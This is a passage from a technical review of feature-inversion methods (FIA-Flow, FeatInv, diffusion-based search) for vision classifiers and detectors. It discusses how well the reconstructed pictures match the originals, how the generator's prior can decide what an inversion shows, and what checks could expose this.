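An inception score measures how realistic and varied a set of pictures is. A classifier labels each picture, and the score is high if the classifier is confident in each label and the labels cover many categories. The score doesn't compare the pictures with the original photographs, so it would stay the same if every cat came out as a perfect dog and every dog as a perfect cat. Elsewhere the article gives values such as 0.33, which is puzzling because the standard score cannot fall below 1.

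For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues compared the pictures with the originals. At layer 36 of an ordinary ResNet-50, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel agreement where higher is better, was 29.9 decibels for the diffusion method and 8.0 for the pixel search. YOLOv2 used the same type of backbone, so its inversions may well have been faithful too, but an inception score does not measure this.

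#### When a prompt supplies the content

Without a text prompt, the diffusion method failed at layer 48 of ResNet-50, with a ratio of only 5.2 decibels. When the researchers added prompts such as "blue sky" or "snow" for photographs with simple backgrounds, the ratio rose to 14.9. The prompts supplied information that the search could not get from the features. In an example from ResNet-18, the prompt "yellow pickup park along the road" did not fit the vehicle well, and the result was no better than without it.

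For a false alarm, the choice of prompt could therefore decide what the picture shows, like the choice of reference photographs in VITAL.

#### A newer detector

In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) inverted YOLO11n, a much more recent detector, along with several classifiers. Their method, FIA-Flow, avoids the slow search by using two networks. The first converts the features into the compressed code of an image generator. The second, adapted from Stable Diffusion, moves that code in a single step towards the codes of real photographs. They trained both networks on 4,096 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 1,000 others.

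For YOLO11n, the second step raised pixel agreement only slightly, from 20.56 to 20.90 decibels. But the share of pictures in which a separate classifier recognised the right category rose from 4.1% to 23.6%.

Across many photographs, the features must have carried information about the object's category that the blurry pictures did not show. The generator's only information about each photograph was the code from the first step, and it could not have hit on the right category out of 1,000 so often by luck. But the classifier got only 23.6% of the finished pictures right, and many of the others presumably look just as sharp, so somebody looking at a single picture can't tell whether it is one of those the classifier got right.

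### FeatInv

In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained an extra network to feed the features into a diffusion model at every step of noise removal, rather than searching. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed, and the prompt is always the same and mentions only image quality. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same features.

They inverted three classifiers: ResNet50, the newer CNN ConvNeXt, and the transformer SwinV2, using features from the last layer that still has a spatial grid. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed the features of the reconstructed picture and compared them with the photograph's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also checked whether the classifier gave the picture and the photograph the same top category.

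| Network | Feature similarity | Same top category | Right category when drawn from its name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 72% |

The last column comes from a baseline in the article's appendix, in which the diffusion model received only a prompt naming the category, with no features. ResNet50 recognised these pictures slightly more often than it matched its own inversions, so a matching category is a weak test. It confirms only that the picture shows the right kind of object. If the original photograph shows a toucan, any stock picture of a toucan would pass.

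Feature similarity is the stricter test, and 0.40 is far below 1. The ResNet50 pictures often showed the right object in the right place but with the wrong colours and textures. The ConvNeXt and SwinV2 pictures were much closer to the originals.

Neukirch and colleagues then showed the pictures to the other two classifiers. The figures are the share with a matching top category:

| Picture made from the features of | Judged by ResNet50 | Judged by ConvNeXt | Judged by SwinV2 |
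|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| SwinV2 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

Feather and colleagues' metamers, made without a prior, mostly failed when tested on other networks. The diffusion model's pictures transfer almost perfectly, as one would expect if the model turns everything into an ordinary photograph. ResNet50 even produced a match more often for pictures made from SwinV2's features than for pictures made from its own. If a match meant that a picture had captured what is particular to ResNet50, pictures made from its own features should match more often.

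Neukirch and colleagues averaged the features of two photographs and inverted the average. Feature similarity was typically lowest at the halfway point, which they took as a sign that such averages are often not well defined. Vondrick and colleagues had earlier inverted midpoints between cars, and an old objection is that those midpoints may not belong to any image. The new result gives that objection some experimental support, though it comes from classifiers.

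### Objects that the features do not specify

Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, suggest a practical use for inversion. A camera sends only features to a server, the server's detector raises an alert, and a reviewer looks at an inversion to check whether the alert is real. Like Vondrick and colleagues with the sea-water patch, the reviewer needs to know what made the detector fire, and a good generator could badly mislead the reviewer about this.

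Suppose a set of features fits 2% of photographs of cars and 1% of photographs of water. A generator trained on street photographs, with 50 cars for every stretch of water, should draw a car in 99% of its samples (50 × 2 against 1 × 1). Given the same features, a generator trained on coastal photographs, with ten stretches of water for every car, should draw water in 83% (10 × 1 against 1 × 2). Both results are right for their own collections. The features do little to distinguish cars from water, but any single sample would look clearly like one or the other.

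Running a second detector on an inverted image would not necessarily expose objects that the inversion had added. In *A Distributed Framework for Privacy-Enhanced Vision Transformers on the Edge* (2025), image-restoration models filled in photographs from fragments, and YOLOv9 sometimes reported objects that, according to the paper, came from unrelated content the restoration had added. The restoration did not use detector features, but a detector that reports added objects in restored photographs would also report them in inversions.

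The most direct check is to compute the picture's own features and compare them with the target. Perera and colleagues did this for five networks, none of them a detector. On ConvNeXt, the cosine distance from the target (1 minus the similarity, so lower is better) was 0.052 for their own method, 0.054 for FIA-Flow, 0.073 for FeatInv and about 0.21 for two trained baselines taken from Zhang and colleagues. FeatInv's pictures scored highest on MUSIQ, which rates a picture without comparing it to the original, even though their features were further from the target than those of the first two methods.

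These distances are hard to interpret without a reference value. The same method gave a distance of 0.591 for the transformer Swin, although its pictures were among the closest to the originals. Mahendran and Vedaldi had divided their HOG errors by the typical distance between two unrelated photographs, and a similar normalisation would help here. For a detector, one should also check that it still reports the same box and category when given the reconstructed picture. Rathjens and colleagues' pictures of DETR's features failed that test.

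Drawing several samples from the same features can show what those features leave open. In the example with cars and water, the coastal generator would draw a car about once in six samples. FeatInv and Perera and colleagues' method both allow this check, but FIA-Flow does not, because it always returns the same picture for the same features. Perera and colleagues drew five pictures for each set of features, but they averaged the scores and did not count how often the object changed. Their method also estimates how uncertain the features leave each part of the picture, and uses that estimate to set the amount of starting noise. Displaying the estimate next to an inversion could show viewers which parts the generator had to fill in.

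Sampling will not reveal a bias that all the samples share, as with the street generator above, so one has to change the prior. Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt, and Rathjens and colleagues changed the error measure of one inverse. Perera and colleagues left the features out of the generator's steps and used them only to choose the starting point. The feature distance rose from 0.052 to 0.070, but the pictures remained fairly realistic, so realism alone would not have revealed the change. A test with two generators trained on different photographs, such as streets and coasts, would reveal more than any of these.

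Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, tries to do without a prior. Shu argues that when many images match the features, the starting point and the prior determine which one a search returns. Shu instead works backwards from the chosen features, step by step, using the network's derivatives at the original photograph. Setting the features to zero gives an empty picture, so the method does not simply print a stored template. But because the derivatives depend on the photograph, some of the visible detail may come from it, much as the sharp outlines in Zeiler and Fergus's projections came from recorded positions. Shu tested the method on image classifiers and a language model. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), which also conditions its inversions on the input photograph, concerns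 classifiers too. The newest inversion methods have rarely been applied to detectors.

The remaining check is to invert an untrained network. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested heat maps by replacing detectors' weights with random ones. Similarly, one could give DETR random weights, train new inverses for it on the same photographs, and repeat the experiment with the green stop sign. If the sign came out red again, the red would come from the inverse, since a network with random weights cannot have learned what colour stop signs are. If it stayed green, training must have made DETR's features less informative about colour. No published inversion of a detector appears to include this test.
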